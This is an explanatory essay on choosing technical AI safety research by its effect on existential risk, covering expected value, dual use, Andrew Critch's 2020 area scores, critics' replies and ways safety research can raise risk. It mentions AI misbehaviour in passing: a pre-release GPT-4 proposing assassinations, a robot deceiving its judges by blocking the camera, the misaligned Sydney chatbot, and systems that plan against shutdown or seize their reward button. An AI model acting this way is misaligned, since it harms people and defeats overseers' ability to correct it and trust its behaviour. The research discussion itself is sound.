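# Choosing technical research for its effect on existential risk from AI: benefit, harm, learning, neglect and the limits of scoring

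## Expected value and the choice of a research area

Technical research on AI safety has grown into dozens of subjects, and a researcher who wants to lower the chance that AI causes human extinction has to choose among them. A doctoral student, for example, might have offers of supervision from two groups. One works on interpretability, the attempt to make the reasoning of AI systems understandable to people. The other works on agent foundations, where researchers look for exact definitions and theorems about what it means to hold goals and make decisions, borrowing heavily from decision theory and game theory.

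Interpretability is much more crowded than agent foundations. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey of the field, lists 44 papers and posts for one line of interpretability work, which tries to split a network's internal activity into separate recognisable concepts. It lists 10 for agent foundations. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch (2020) gave reasons for working on either. Critch thought better interpretability would make developers less likely to misjudge what they have built, and might let rival institutions or governments see enough of each other's systems to sign treaties about them. People in agent foundations question assumptions that other safety researchers take for granted. But a deep understanding of decisions could also help advertisers control public opinion, or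 help someone build a powerful decision-making system at odds with human survival.

### Existential safety, safety and alignment

Critch defines existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks to humanity at least as grave as extinction. It is part of AI safety, which covers risks of any size, including a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. But a method that works for everyday risks may fail for existential ones. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, give the off switch as an example. Turning off a faulty machine is usually a good remedy. It fails if a country's food distribution depends on the system, because no government could accept the disruption, or if the system can plan against its own shutdown. A team that had tested its off switch only on weaker systems might keep trusting it for stronger ones.

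The tolerable failure rate differs too, because engineers can learn from a crash but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Critch considers a simple case in which people hand a task to an AI system a million times, and any one failure could cause such a catastrophe. To be 55% sure of avoiding it throughout, they would have to be about 99.99994% sure of avoiding it each time.

Some funders build the distinction into their rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* pay for doctoral work on existential safety, and a thesis on preventing car collisions does not automatically qualify. Interpretability counts only "to the extent that" it helps people work out whether a system could cause an existential catastrophe, and the institute applies a similar test to formal theories of advanced AI. So neither of the student's options would qualify by name alone. The institute's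 *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also grades AI companies on existential safety as a separate domain. This was the industry's weakest domain, with no company scoring above a C− and most scoring a D or lower.

Alignment means getting an AI system to do, or at least try to do, what a particular person or institution wants. Definitions vary on whose wishes count; *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) uses the developer's intentions as the standard. Under any of these definitions, an aligned system can still be dangerous if the people it serves want something dangerous. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) gives the example of China, where the internet regulator reportedly requires AI companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline to answer. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A model that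 declines them all is well aligned with the regulator. Censorship is far less severe than extinction, but the training methods are the same ones that safety researchers use, and they work regardless of who decides what the model should do.

Critch gives another reason for keeping the aims apart, and says it was about half the motive for writing the 2020 essay. Most alignment research considers one person and one AI system. Once that problem is solved, many people and firms will each have a system that serves them well, and these systems will interact. Together they could do harm that none of their owners asked for.

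### Expected value and the marginal researcher

The student cannot know what either field will lead to. The usual way to compare uncertain choices is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In an example with invented figures, interpretability research as a whole has a 30% chance of lowering the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2 percentage points. It has a 10% chance of raising that probability by 1 point, because firms use the tools to build dangerous systems sooner. Otherwise it makes no difference. The expected reduction is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points and the expected increase is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 points, so the field's net expected value is 0.5 points. In the same example, agent foundations has a net expected value of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 points.

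On these figures interpretability is more than twice as valuable, but the student is not deciding whether either field should exist. What matters is the student's marginal contribution: the difference that one more researcher makes, given what everyone else would do anyway. Say that a newcomer adds a thousandth to the effect of the large field and a hundredth to the effect of the small one. The student's work is then worth 0.0005 points in interpretability and 0.002 points in agent foundations, four times as much. (Small as it looks, a reduction of 0.002 points in the risk of extinction, applied to eight billion people, comes to 160,000 lives. This is why people who reason in this way take such fractions seriously.)

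A researcher's marginal contribution is not the field's value divided by its headcount. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, expect a researcher to have less impact on a problem that is already crowded. The contribution also depends on who would otherwise have taken the place. If the interpretability group would have admitted an applicant almost as good, the student adds only the difference between the two, adjusted for what the other applicant does instead. Guest and colleagues make a similar point about funding. Companies already have strong reasons to make their models more useful, so a public funder that pays for alignment work with that effect may only replace money the companies would have spent.

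### Dual use

Results are dual use when they can serve both safety and harm. Ball and Hackemann observe that the methods that stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb can also stop it from discussing a historical event. Users can also cause harm without malice, and the firms in the invented example that used interpretability tools to build dangerous systems sooner may have meant well.

Most safety research is dual use to some degree, so calling a project dual use is little help in deciding whether to pursue it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. The blog post *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* argues that RLHF is both an alignment technique and a way of making AI more capable, though people argue over which it is. According to the post, the proper complaint against RLHF is that it brings too little alignment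 for the acceleration it causes.

A ratio of expected benefit to expected harm is better than a yes or no, but it leaves out the size of the effect. A field with an expected benefit of 0.6 points and an expected harm of 0.1 has the same ratio as one with 0.06 and 0.01, but ten times the effect. The difference between benefit and harm leaves out how much an error in the estimates matters. A benefit of 5.5 points and a harm of 5.0 also leave a net benefit of 0.5, but if the true benefit is a tenth lower than the estimate, the field does more harm than good. With 0.6 and 0.1, the same error only lowers the net benefit to 0.44. It is safer to report benefit and harm separately.

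### Areas, directions and projects

Critch uses "research area" for a topic that groups already work on and publish about. A direction is where one would like the research to go. For example, interpretability is an area, and persuading people in it to build tools that governments could use to check each other's compliance with a treaty would be a direction. A project is a single piece of work with its own question and method. Anthropic's 2025 list of research it would like to see includes one project that would make a set of models with similar abilities but different personalities and compare how they behave.

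The value of a research area depends on what its members will probably produce and who will probably use it, which may differ from what a newcomer hopes for. Critch expected companies to find interpretability a bottleneck in product development, and expected to lose some enthusiasm for it if commercial or military aims took over. A research direction can look much better than its area, because its value is estimated on the assumption that somebody follows it. Individual projects can also be far better or worse than the area they belong to. Critch thinks that an arbitrary contribution to agent foundations is not necessarily helpful, while one aimed at a real ethical problem could be extremely helpful. Since a student will work on a particular project, a judgement of the area is only a first estimate. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the X-Risk Sheet to help researchers analyse how a single paper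 bears on existential risk.

### An equation for the choice

One line can hold these considerations together:

V = m(B − C) + L

V is the expected value of joining an area, measured as a reduction in existential risk. B is the expected reduction in risk from the ways people will use the area's results, and C is the expected increase. The share that one more researcher adds is m. L is the later benefit of what the researcher learns, even if the results prove useless. The equation is meant to organise the discussion and does not come from the literature. The figures below, like the earlier ones, are invented.

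| | B | C | m | m(B − C) | L | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 |
| Agent foundations | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.0003 | 0.0023 |

With these values for learning, interpretability scores slightly higher after all. Critch would dispute the values, because he judged agent foundations the most educational of the ten areas in the essay. L is outside the bracket because the student carries the learning into later work, possibly in another field. Critch recommends applying insights from agent foundations to interpretability and other areas.

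If C is larger than B, the bracket is negative and m multiplies the harm. A capable researcher who joins a small, harmful field does more harm than they would in a large one, so a shortage of researchers is not in itself a reason to enter a field.

Using a single m for both B and C is a simplification. Companies will look for profitable uses of interpretability with or without the student, but tools for verifying treaties may not be built until someone who cares about them does the work. A student who builds those tools adds a larger share to B than to C, so the equation undervalues the work. It overvalues the work of a student who gives companies a method they would otherwise have found years later.

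### ARCHES

Critch and Krueger had covered much of the same material in June 2020, in prose and without scores. Their paper, ARCHES, focuses mainly on what they call prepotent AI, technology that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that no group of people could stop once it was in use. They describe 29 research directions that might help to avert such a catastrophe, and arrange them by the number of parties involved, from one person with one AI system to many people with many systems. For each direction, they explain how it could reduce existential risk and, in a separate passage, how it could do harm. They write that "the result would have been a very empty document" if they had kept only directions without possible bad effects.

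Critch and Krueger's entry on transparency, which covers interpretability, is typical in describing both benefit and harm. Developers who could inspect a system's workings before release might discover in time that it was dangerous. But the same tools might also let engineers build far more complex systems, and then fail on the most powerful ones. The entry on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that software meets a specification, describes a subtler harm. If researchers publish all their safety tests, developers can fix only the faults those tests detect and overlook the rest. Critch and Krueger conclude that when the stakes are very high, developers should not have access to some tests until the final decision on release.

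Critch and Krueger decline to rank the directions, and one of their arguments suggests how hard a ranking would be. A breakthrough in getting one system to serve one person would help researchers who study the harder problem of many people and many systems, because they could build on it. It may also lead companies to release many such systems before anyone understands how they will interact. Whether the breakthrough does more good than harm depends on how far research on the harder problem has got by then, so B and C for one field can change with progress in another. Critch and Krueger call their method of assessment "highly rudimentary". Five months later Critch, writing alone, gave ten research areas scores out of ten, which raised the further problem of what such scores can mean.

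## Critch's 2020 scores for ten AI research areas

In the 2020 essay, Critch scored each area out of ten for its helpfulness to existential safety and its educational value. He also scored its neglect in 2015 and 2020, and forecast its score for 2030. The table's second column gives the simplest setting to which each area applies, by the number of people and AI systems involved.

| Research area | People / AI systems | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
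|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness (reliability in unfamiliar conditions) | 0 / 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (theory of goals and decisions) | 0 / 1 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (several systems learning together by trial and error) | 0 / many | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning (inferring what people want) | 1 / 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
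| Side-effect minimisation (avoiding unintended damage) | 1 / 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 1 / 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 1 / 1 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness in machine learning | many / 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | many / 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability in machine learning | many / many | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

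Critch thought that problems lower in the table were, roughly, more important and more neglected. The three areas without people scored 1 to 3 for helpfulness, and the three with many people scored 6 to 8. But the four areas with one person and one system ranged from 1 to 8, so the social setting alone does not determine the score.

### What the scores measure

Critch estimates an area's helpfulness by asking which services will probably become possible through contributions to it, and whether those services will help prevent an existential catastrophe. He counts all likely uses, including those the researcher never intended.

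Educational value is how much more effective a researcher who cares about existential safety might become by studying or contributing to the area. Critch judges neglect by comparing an area's technical progress with the progress it needs. A fashionable area can therefore still be neglected, though Critch grants that "buzz" attracts people and so helps predict later progress.

Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective". They came out of two years of work on ARCHES, and Critch made them with "essentially zero deference" to the judgement of other researchers. Critch conceded that this was unusual in academic work and might seem rude, but hoped that sharing unpolished opinions would get others talking. Critch also disclaimed expertise in science, technology and society, the study of how inventions and societies affect each other. This is a serious gap, because most of the reasons behind the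 scores are predictions about how companies, regulators and researchers will behave.

The table has no row for alignment as a whole. Critch classed intent alignment, the attempt to make a system at least try to do what its user wants, as a research direction rather than an area because researchers had published too little on it. The closest row is preference learning, and Critch also assessed alignment when explaining that score.

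### Governance demands

Most of the higher scores rest on a theory of how a technical paper could lower the risk of extinction. The theory starts from what Critch calls governance demands, which are social and political pressures for AI to have or avoid certain effects on society as a whole. People may demand that AI be fair, that it not damage civic life, or that it not wipe out humanity. Critch saw Twitter's civic integrity policy as a response to such pressure from the company's employees and the public.

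A company that meets a demand of this kind also shows that it can be met, which makes it harder for competitors to claim that the technology does not exist. This matters because lawmakers and professional bodies usually impose only rules that look achievable. Companies can call a demand unreasonable, and may sincerely believe it, when the necessary methods are ten years of research away, but this is harder when the methods are one year away or already exist.

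Researchers can therefore guess which governance demands will arise over the next 10 to 30 years, start work on the methods early and publish what they find. Suppose a parliament wants to forbid banks and ministries from using any AI system whose reasoning an inspector cannot follow. Interpretability methods would make this law a technical standard rather than a ban on AI, which would probably fail. Critch calls this work anticipating, legitimising and fulfilling governance demands, and considers it the most important thing a computer scientist can do for existential safety. If researchers oversell their methods, though, people will stop believing them when they say that a demand is feasible.

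In the comments on Critch's essay, Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, doubted that missing technology was holding back regulation. Makers of medical devices, including those that contain AI, have to document every step of development and testing, and a regulator can audit the records and keep a product off the market. Governments could apply the same procedure to powerful AI without any technical innovation, so Holtman ranked interpretability, fairness and accountability lower than Critch did. Holtman's point is good for rules about records and inspections, but Critch's theory fits better where a rule requires the system itself to have some property, as in the parliament's case.

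### Reasons for the low scores

Out-of-distribution robustness is reliability under conditions that differ from those in training, such as when a hospital buys a diagnostic program trained on another hospital's scans. Critch gave it a score of 1. Critch expected progress mainly to let companies deploy more AI sooner, but the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed this. Critch also found that people in the field thought little about society. The closest thing to an exception was a 2018 paper by Thomas Dietterich on robust human organisations, which had eight citations.

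In multi-agent reinforcement learning (2), several systems learn by trial and error while they interact. Companies would most likely use the results to run fleets of fast-moving machines that might endanger society. The most promising projects look for ways to get separately trained, competing systems to cooperate, since conflicts between fleets could harm bystanders. But machines that cooperate well with one another could do so at people's expense.

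Agent foundations scored only 3, although Critch thought it central to AI safety and ethics and had written or co-written two of the papers the essay recommends. The score is for an arbitrary contribution to the area, and it is low because the same theory could help advertisers or the builders of a dangerous system. Critch advised researchers to be selective about applications. Using the theory in interpretability, fairness, social choice or accountability is probably good on balance, but using it to speed up machine learning in general is not obviously good. Critch did not recommend keeping results secret, because fundamental theory is hard to communicate even when people try.

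Researchers in preference learning (1) try to infer what people want, in a form that can guide an AI system. RLHF is one of their methods. Critch expected the main users of this research to be companies that model their customers just well enough to sell them products and get them to click on advertisements.

The same reasoning led Critch to the essay's most contested conclusion, that contributions to alignment are generally unhelpful to existential safety. Companies will deploy powerful systems sooner if those systems follow instructions, and governments will have less time to negotiate treaties about them. Critch considered two ways alignment research might still prevent extinction. It could serve as a metaphor for the larger task of keeping the global effects of AI compatible with human life, but the metaphor leaves out the interactions among many systems, where Critch expected the hardest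 problems. Or someone could use aligned systems to govern other powerful technology and make the world safer, which Critch considered essentially a plan to take over the world. Critch therefore concluded that the value of alignment research in its 2020 form "remains educational".

Critch expected this to offend people, and explained why by comparing the situation with 2011. That year, after a talk by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, Critch became convinced that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment work, which AI researchers then thought premature. By 2020, Critch expected alignment to take off too and create a need for "AI civility", which alignment researchers thought premature.

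Side-effect minimisation scored 4 because its researchers mostly worked on harm to a system's own user, which is the easier half of the problem. If a household robot breaks its owner's lamp, the owner will complain to the manufacturer. Harm to outsiders is harder to detect, and harder still when several systems cause it together, because the law copes best when one party is responsible. Critch would have given more credit for work on these shared harms.

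### Reasons for the high scores

Human-robot interaction (6) requires researchers to think about real people and their weaknesses. Critch wanted most AI researchers to move into it, and put the chance of this happening at more than 1% if a hundred more people made that shift their goal. Some work in the area aims to deceive people, but Critch recommended the area anyway because readers of the essay were unlikely to do that work. This reasoning fits poorly with a score that is supposed to count every likely use of the research, including what others build on a well-meaning reader's results.

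Fairness (6) gives researchers practice in encoding a value that serves all of society in software. Fairness also bears directly on extinction, since putting all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say is unfair. Critch hoped that a concern for fairness would make people resist the early release of systems that concentrate power in a few hands.

Computational social choice (7) deals with algorithms that turn the wishes or information of many individuals into a group decision, as a voting system does. The score depends on Critch's forecast that companies would learn to align very powerful AI with individual users and then sell it widely, because selling brings in money and hoarding would look antisocial. Critch expected that so many capable systems would make society too complicated and too fast for people to follow. Other algorithms would then have to keep these systems answerable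 to human wellbeing, and somebody would have to decide by what principles. Critch thought it a terrible idea to leave that question to future AI systems, because people who had not worked on it themselves could not tell whether the answers were reasonable.

Critch also argues that interpretability (8) could let outsiders hold developers to account for the principles built into a system before it did serious damage. The argument about treaties has some support in game theory. Critch cites work by Joseph Halpern and others on "translucent" players, who can partly see what the others intend and can find it easier to cooperate. The public was already demanding interpretability in 2020, so results would immediately show that governments could ask for it.

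Accountability (8) research aims to make it possible to hold people and institutions responsible for what their AI systems do. Critch compared AI companies with drug companies, which need certification, standard safety procedures and outside audits to make synthetic viruses, even if they never intend to release them. In 2020 a technology company could develop any algorithm it liked in a private laboratory. Critch praised the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, for establishing that governments may regulate how companies use data. But DeepMind's AlphaZero had reached superhuman strength at board games without human data, so Critch thought society would eventually have to regulate private computing too. He also thought researchers who were uncomfortable with opaque software might come to feel the same about the companies that make it.

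Holtman's objection applies with particular force here. Certification, standard procedures and audits are exactly the kind of rule that needs no new computer science.

Much of the credit Critch gives human-robot interaction, fairness and accountability is for supposedly making researchers more attentive to society. That benefit would arise even if nobody used their results, so it does not come from the services by which Critch defines helpfulness. It is close to educational value, which has its own column. Critch offers only impressions as evidence that researchers change in this way, and someone who has spent years making loan decisions fairer may or may not become more careful about extinction.

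### The case for alignment and robustness

Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper that heads Critch's list of educational work on preference learning, set out a more direct case for alignment in a comment on the essay. AI systems may come to pursue things that nobody wants, and this could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. Research that gives developers better control over what their systems try to do lowers this risk, because the systems are then more likely to try to do what the developers want. The argument doesn't rely on a metaphor or require anyone to take over the world. Aligned systems might, for example, help people negotiate agreements. Christiano asked which step Critch rejected. Perhaps Critch thought that developers would get this control anyway, that they would not deploy anything until they had it, or that other risks were larger.

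Critch's reply to that comment discussed only deployment dates. He came closest to answering the point about alignment in another exchange. Christiano had suggested that firms and governments could use aligned AI much as individuals would, and that AI systems could represent people in markets and democracies. Christiano thought improving those institutions was extremely important, but that computer scientists were probably not the best people to do it. Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful agent does not make society healthier and may speed up its destruction. He argued that AI systems have to fit into society as well as serve their users, so other people must be able to see what the systems are doing and that it is fair. Otherwise, he said, people will fight over them. Critch thought this was necessary to get existential risk below about 3% or 1%.

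A commenter called Nisan used Critch's own governance theory to argue for the value of alignment research. Left to themselves, companies might release systems with slipshod alignment. If better methods existed, the public could reasonably demand that no company sell a product that does things literally nobody wants. Alignment research would therefore help to legitimise that demand, which Nisan considered one of the most important.

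Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, made a similar argument in more detail. Governance demands come in ordinary words, such as "be fair", so developers first have to work out which behaviour counts as fair. Then they need a training signal that rewards that behaviour, which Shah calls the specification problem. Finally, they have to make sure the system still behaves this way in situations that were not covered in training, which is the problem of out-of-distribution robustness. In Shah's view, four of the six papers on Critch's preference-learning list clearly deal with the specification problem. Shah expected work on specification and robustness together to succeed within a decade for some demands, such as requiring that a chatbot almost never deceive people into thinking it is human.

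So the two areas that scored 1 supply the methods needed to meet the demands that the higher scores depend on. Critch did not reply to Shah in the thread. The possible objection that companies will develop these methods without encouragement is mainly about neglect, which has its own columns. Shah's argument is hard to dismiss because it starts from Critch's view of the risks, and it suggests that both areas deserve more than 1.

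Daniel Filan thought Critch wrote as if pressure for accountability were good by default, and as if rules made by the European Union were the same as control by Europeans. Established firms sometimes capture their regulator, which then favors them over newcomers, and people also regulate activities they know nothing about. Still, Filan agreed that existential safety would probably gain if more people could make demands on AI companies, because almost everybody wants humanity to survive, and outsiders may be less biased about how dangerous a company's products are.

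Critch answered that the GDPR was valuable because it started a process through which governments could later impose better rules, such as limits on systems that manipulate their users. Critch also considered fairness a useful demand because people fight less when things are fair. But Critch accepted Filan's conclusion that researchers should support only legitimate demands and not assume that demands are usually legitimate. This makes the theory harder to apply, because a researcher has to judge who is likely to ask for a method, and for what purpose, before counting its feasibility as a benefit. For example, the Chinese regulator's list of forbidden prompts is also a governance demand, and companies can meet it with alignment methods.

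### Which risks are largest

Christiano and Shah both suspected that most of the essay's unusual opinions came from unusual estimates of the size of the various risks. Shah put the risk of an existentially bad alignment failure at 10% if nobody made a special effort to prevent it, and was much more optimistic than Critch that society would cope with governance problems.

Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, separated the problem of aligning one system with one user from that of aligning all systems with society as a whole. Which problem deserves more work depends on how fast each would advance anyway, how hard each is, whether the second can make progress before the first, and how bad life would be for everyone else if AI served only a powerful minority. Kosoy was not convinced that Critch had shown the second problem to be more urgent. Critch replied that most of the extinction risk from AI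 came from failures at the level of society, and wrote a follow-up essay to illustrate them.

*My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) later put the chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI at about 85%. The estimate combines 35 percentage points for losing control of one of the first systems with general intelligence and 50 for "industrial dehumanization", a slower process in which businesses automate until the economy can run without people and no longer provides for them. The slower process could happen even if the machines always followed their instructions. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch believed that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals.

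These estimates help explain the low scores for alignment. Critch gives humanity a 65% chance of surviving the first danger, loss of control, but only a 15% chance of surviving both. About 77% of the worlds that survive the first are therefore lost to the second (50 ÷ 65). If a perfect solution to loss of control changed nothing else, the rescued worlds would face the same later odds, and the chance of surviving both dangers would rise only to 23%. A perfect solution to the second danger would raise it to 65%. The result is very different with Shah's 10% risk for the first danger and an invented 2% for the second.

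| | Survival as things stand | If loss of control is solved | If the later danger is solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch's 2024 estimates | 15% | 23% | 65% |
| 10% first danger, 2% second | 88% | 98% | 90% |

Both people could agree on what alignment research achieves and still rank it in opposite ways. The table also leaves out any harm from faster deployment, which would matter more to Critch because the second danger is much larger on Critch's figures.

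Critch's position had changed in other respects by 2024. The 2020 essay had described alignment research as generally unhelpful apart from its educational value. Critch was now glad that people were working on obedience in AI systems, because it helps with much of the first danger. This comes close to accepting Christiano's direct case. Critch also no longer considered loss of control neglected among effective altruists, who try to do good by evidence and calculation.

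The remedy had changed as well. Critch now thought effective altruists relied too heavily on technical research and government policy, and had co-founded a healthcare company. Industries such as healthcare and farming need people to serve, so if they prosper they will have a commercial reason to lobby for human survival. Critch still spent a day or a day and a half each week on the control problem and wanted governments to ban fully automated AI research.

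Critch's later forecast fits poorly with the timeline of the governance theory. In 2020 Critch was looking for demands that would arise over the next 10 to 30 years. Four years later Critch put 28 of the 35 points for loss of control before 2030, so methods that matured in the 2030s would come too late for most of that danger. They could still help with the slower process, most of which Critch expected between 2030 and 2040. By September 2026 Christiano also saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

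## How safety research can increase risk

Some of Critch's low scores reflect harms that the research might do, through either misuse or intended use. Advertisers who use decision theory to control public opinion are misusing it, whereas companies that deploy sooner because robustness research has made their systems more reliable are using that research as intended.

Safety research can raise existential risk in at least four ways. Somebody may misuse the results, or the results may make AI generally more capable. The results may also bring deployment forward, or lead people to believe a system is safer than it is. Each needs its own precautions. For example, keeping a method secret may prevent misuse, but the company that developed it can still deploy a system sooner because of it.

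### Four routes to harm

OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF in two rounds, first to make it as helpful as possible and then to make it harmless. Guest and colleagues describe a test of the model between the two rounds. The tester played an opponent of AI who wanted to slow the technology down, and the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field, with names and reasons. OpenAI never intended to release this version. But the first round had made the model helpful, as intended, and anyone who misuses the method by skipping the second round gets a model that will help with crimes.

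Safety research can also make AI more capable as a by-product, which researchers call a capabilities externality. Guest and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on models that can handle longer texts. According to the paper, the work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms a trained network has learned. Safety methods can also make a chatbot more useful, so that more people pay for it and the company can spend the revenue on training a stronger model.

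Guest and colleagues suspect that accidental insights matter little because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable on purpose. Charlie Steiner (2023), in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, thinks the crowd is smaller than it looks. A leading machine-learning conference in 2022 had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper was about a fiftieth of that subfield. Most of those papers dealt with present-day products, and Steiner guesses that robustness work relevant to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) has an effective crowd of about ten. Researchers who choose topics for their importance to very powerful AI will tend to find results that also help to build it.

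Earlier deployment can be harmful even if nobody misuses the system and everybody judges its risks correctly. A developer will not deploy a system that is very likely to cause a catastrophe, because the developer would suffer too. A very safe system does little harm when deployed. A system between these extremes can be safe enough for the developer to profit from it but still too dangerous for everyone else. Guest and colleagues call this range the dangerous valley, and Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, calls it the "ditch of danger". Krueger imagines a developer who could earn a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 deaths. The developer personally faces only a one-in-a-million chance of dying, which many people would accept for a billion dollars.

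Suppose an AI system had a 1% chance of killing everybody, and nobody would have deployed it. Safety research that cuts the chance to one in a million makes the system 10,000 times safer. It also raises the risk to humanity from zero to one in a million, because the developer now deploys it. If developers deployed a million such systems, with independent risks, the chance of extinction would be about 63%.

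False reassurance is different because the people deciding on deployment misjudge the risk. Guest and colleagues give the example of a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded. A company could make the same mistake about a model's intentions. One system's good behavior can also falsely reassure people about the whole technology. Microsoft released a version of its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that was blatantly misaligned, although RLHF could probably have made it behave better. Guest and colleagues think it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't do this, because Sydney caused little harm and made more people worry about alignment. If Sydney had behaved well, people might have concluded that the methods of the time would also work on much stronger systems.

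That argument assumes that people learn from the warning, and it would be a poor reason to leave known faults in a system that could do serious damage. The difference between the last two routes still matters for policy. Outside auditors can correct a developer's mistaken view of the risk, but they are less useful when the developer understands the risk and accepts it because other people will bear most of it. Guest and colleagues suggest licences for that case, which would let a regulator block the deployment.

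### Three meanings of "dual use"

Steiner finds that people use "dual use" in three ways and often mix them up. In its ordinary meaning, the term describes what a technology can do by itself. Nuclear technology can produce electricity or bombs, which is clear without predicting how governments will behave. Similarly, software for discovering drugs can also help to design poisons.

Alignment researchers often call a result dual use if it advances both alignment and capabilities. They usually judge this by the result's effect on current systems, which may be weak evidence of its effect on superintelligent ones.

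Steiner prefers a meaning of "dual use" that comes from strategy games in which players unlock technologies one after another. Here, some of the final technologies are safe kinds of superintelligent AI and others are dangerous kinds, and the hastiest developers will build whichever becomes possible first. A technology is good if giving it to everyone would improve the chances of reaching a safe kind first, given how the other players behave. Research is dual use in this sense if it is an important step towards both good and bad technologies.

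A result can fit one meaning without fitting the others. A method that makes chatbots slightly better at following instructions and at arithmetic advances both alignment and capabilities, but it may lead to nothing important. Steiner is less worried about alignment research that makes existing products 5% better than about research that opens up entirely new abilities. A theorem could open up such abilities even if it has no effect on current models. The theorem's value can also change after publication, because it depends on what other groups have discovered and plan to build.

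Steiner also separates inherent from instrumental dual use. Alignment is inherently useful to companies because they want AI that does what people ask. Robustness is instrumental, since a researcher may need it for one part of an alignment plan while a company uses it for something else and ignores the rest. Steiner finds inherent dual use somewhat less threatening, because a method good enough to make dangerous AI workable is presumably good enough for safe AI too. There are exceptions, such as rewarding a system whenever a person presses a button. A weak system would do useful work to earn the reward, but a strong one might take control of the button. The method would make such systems profitable before anyone knew how to make the strong ones safe.

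### Two models of deployment

Critch and Christiano disagreed about what happens when AI becomes more reliable. Christiano suspected Critch was assuming that companies deploy a system once its reliability reaches a fixed threshold. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, such as reliability and speed. Critch confirmed that he was assuming a threshold. He thought reliability mattered so much in real deployment decisions that it was roughly correct to treat it as the only factor.

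In a hypothetical example, a system's reliability starts at 70 and its speed at 50, and both rise by 5 points a year. A research group then finds a method that immediately adds 5 points to reliability.

| The company deploys when | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 90 | Year 4, with reliability 90 | Year 3, with reliability 90 |
| Reliability plus speed reaches 160 | Year 4, with reliability 90 and speed 70 | Year 3.5, with reliability 92.5 and speed 67.5 |

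Under the fixed threshold, the company uses the whole gain in reliability to deploy earlier. The public gets a system that is no more reliable and has a year less to prepare for it. Under the combined threshold, the company deploys half a year earlier, but the system keeps half of the gain in reliability.

The share that survives can be calculated for other cases. Let r be the yearly rise in reliability, s the yearly rise in speed, and w the weight that the company gives to speed. The company gets closer to its threshold by r + ws points a year, so a research gain of g points brings deployment forward by g/(r + ws) years. The system misses that much ordinary progress in reliability, and the share of the gain that survives is

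ws / (r + ws)

In the example this is 5/10, or a half. If reliability is dominant, as Critch believed, w might be only 0.1, and the share falls to 0.5/5.5, or about 9%. But if speed rises by 50 points a year instead of 5, the share returns to a half even with the low weight. So the share depends on how fast the other qualities are improving and how much companies care about them. AI systems have been improving quickly in many ways at once, which makes Christiano's model more favourable to safety research than it first appears.

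The same arithmetic shows the effect of false reassurance. Suppose the method adds 5 points to measured reliability but only 2 to true reliability. Under the fixed threshold, the company still deploys in year 3, when measured reliability is 90, but true reliability is 87 instead of the 90 it would have been at deployment without the method. Under the combined threshold, the company deploys in year 3.5 with true reliability of 89.5, so the method still does slight harm.

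Critch claimed that robustness research contributes little directly to humanity's long-term fate. He did not conclude that people should avoid it for bringing deployment forward. To show that the research does harm, one would also need to show that the lost time would have been useful, for example because governments would have used it to negotiate a treaty.

Release records could help to decide between the models. If companies hold back finished systems until they pass a safety test, release them soon afterwards, and do so whether or not a rival is ahead, this favours a fixed threshold. Sudden improvements in safety methods would provide another test. If releases then speed up and the failure rate at release stays the same, that supports Critch. If the failure rate falls, or if companies accept more failures in especially fast or capable systems, the combined threshold fits better.

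Anthropic's release of its Mythos models in 2026 looks much like the use of a fixed threshold. In April the company announced Claude Mythos but said it could not give the public access because hackers might use it to break into computer networks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). In June it released Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against such uses. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months before this release, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had had the models since February and had waited for stronger cyber safeguards. If those safeguards had been ready in April, Anthropic would probably have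 released the model to the public then.

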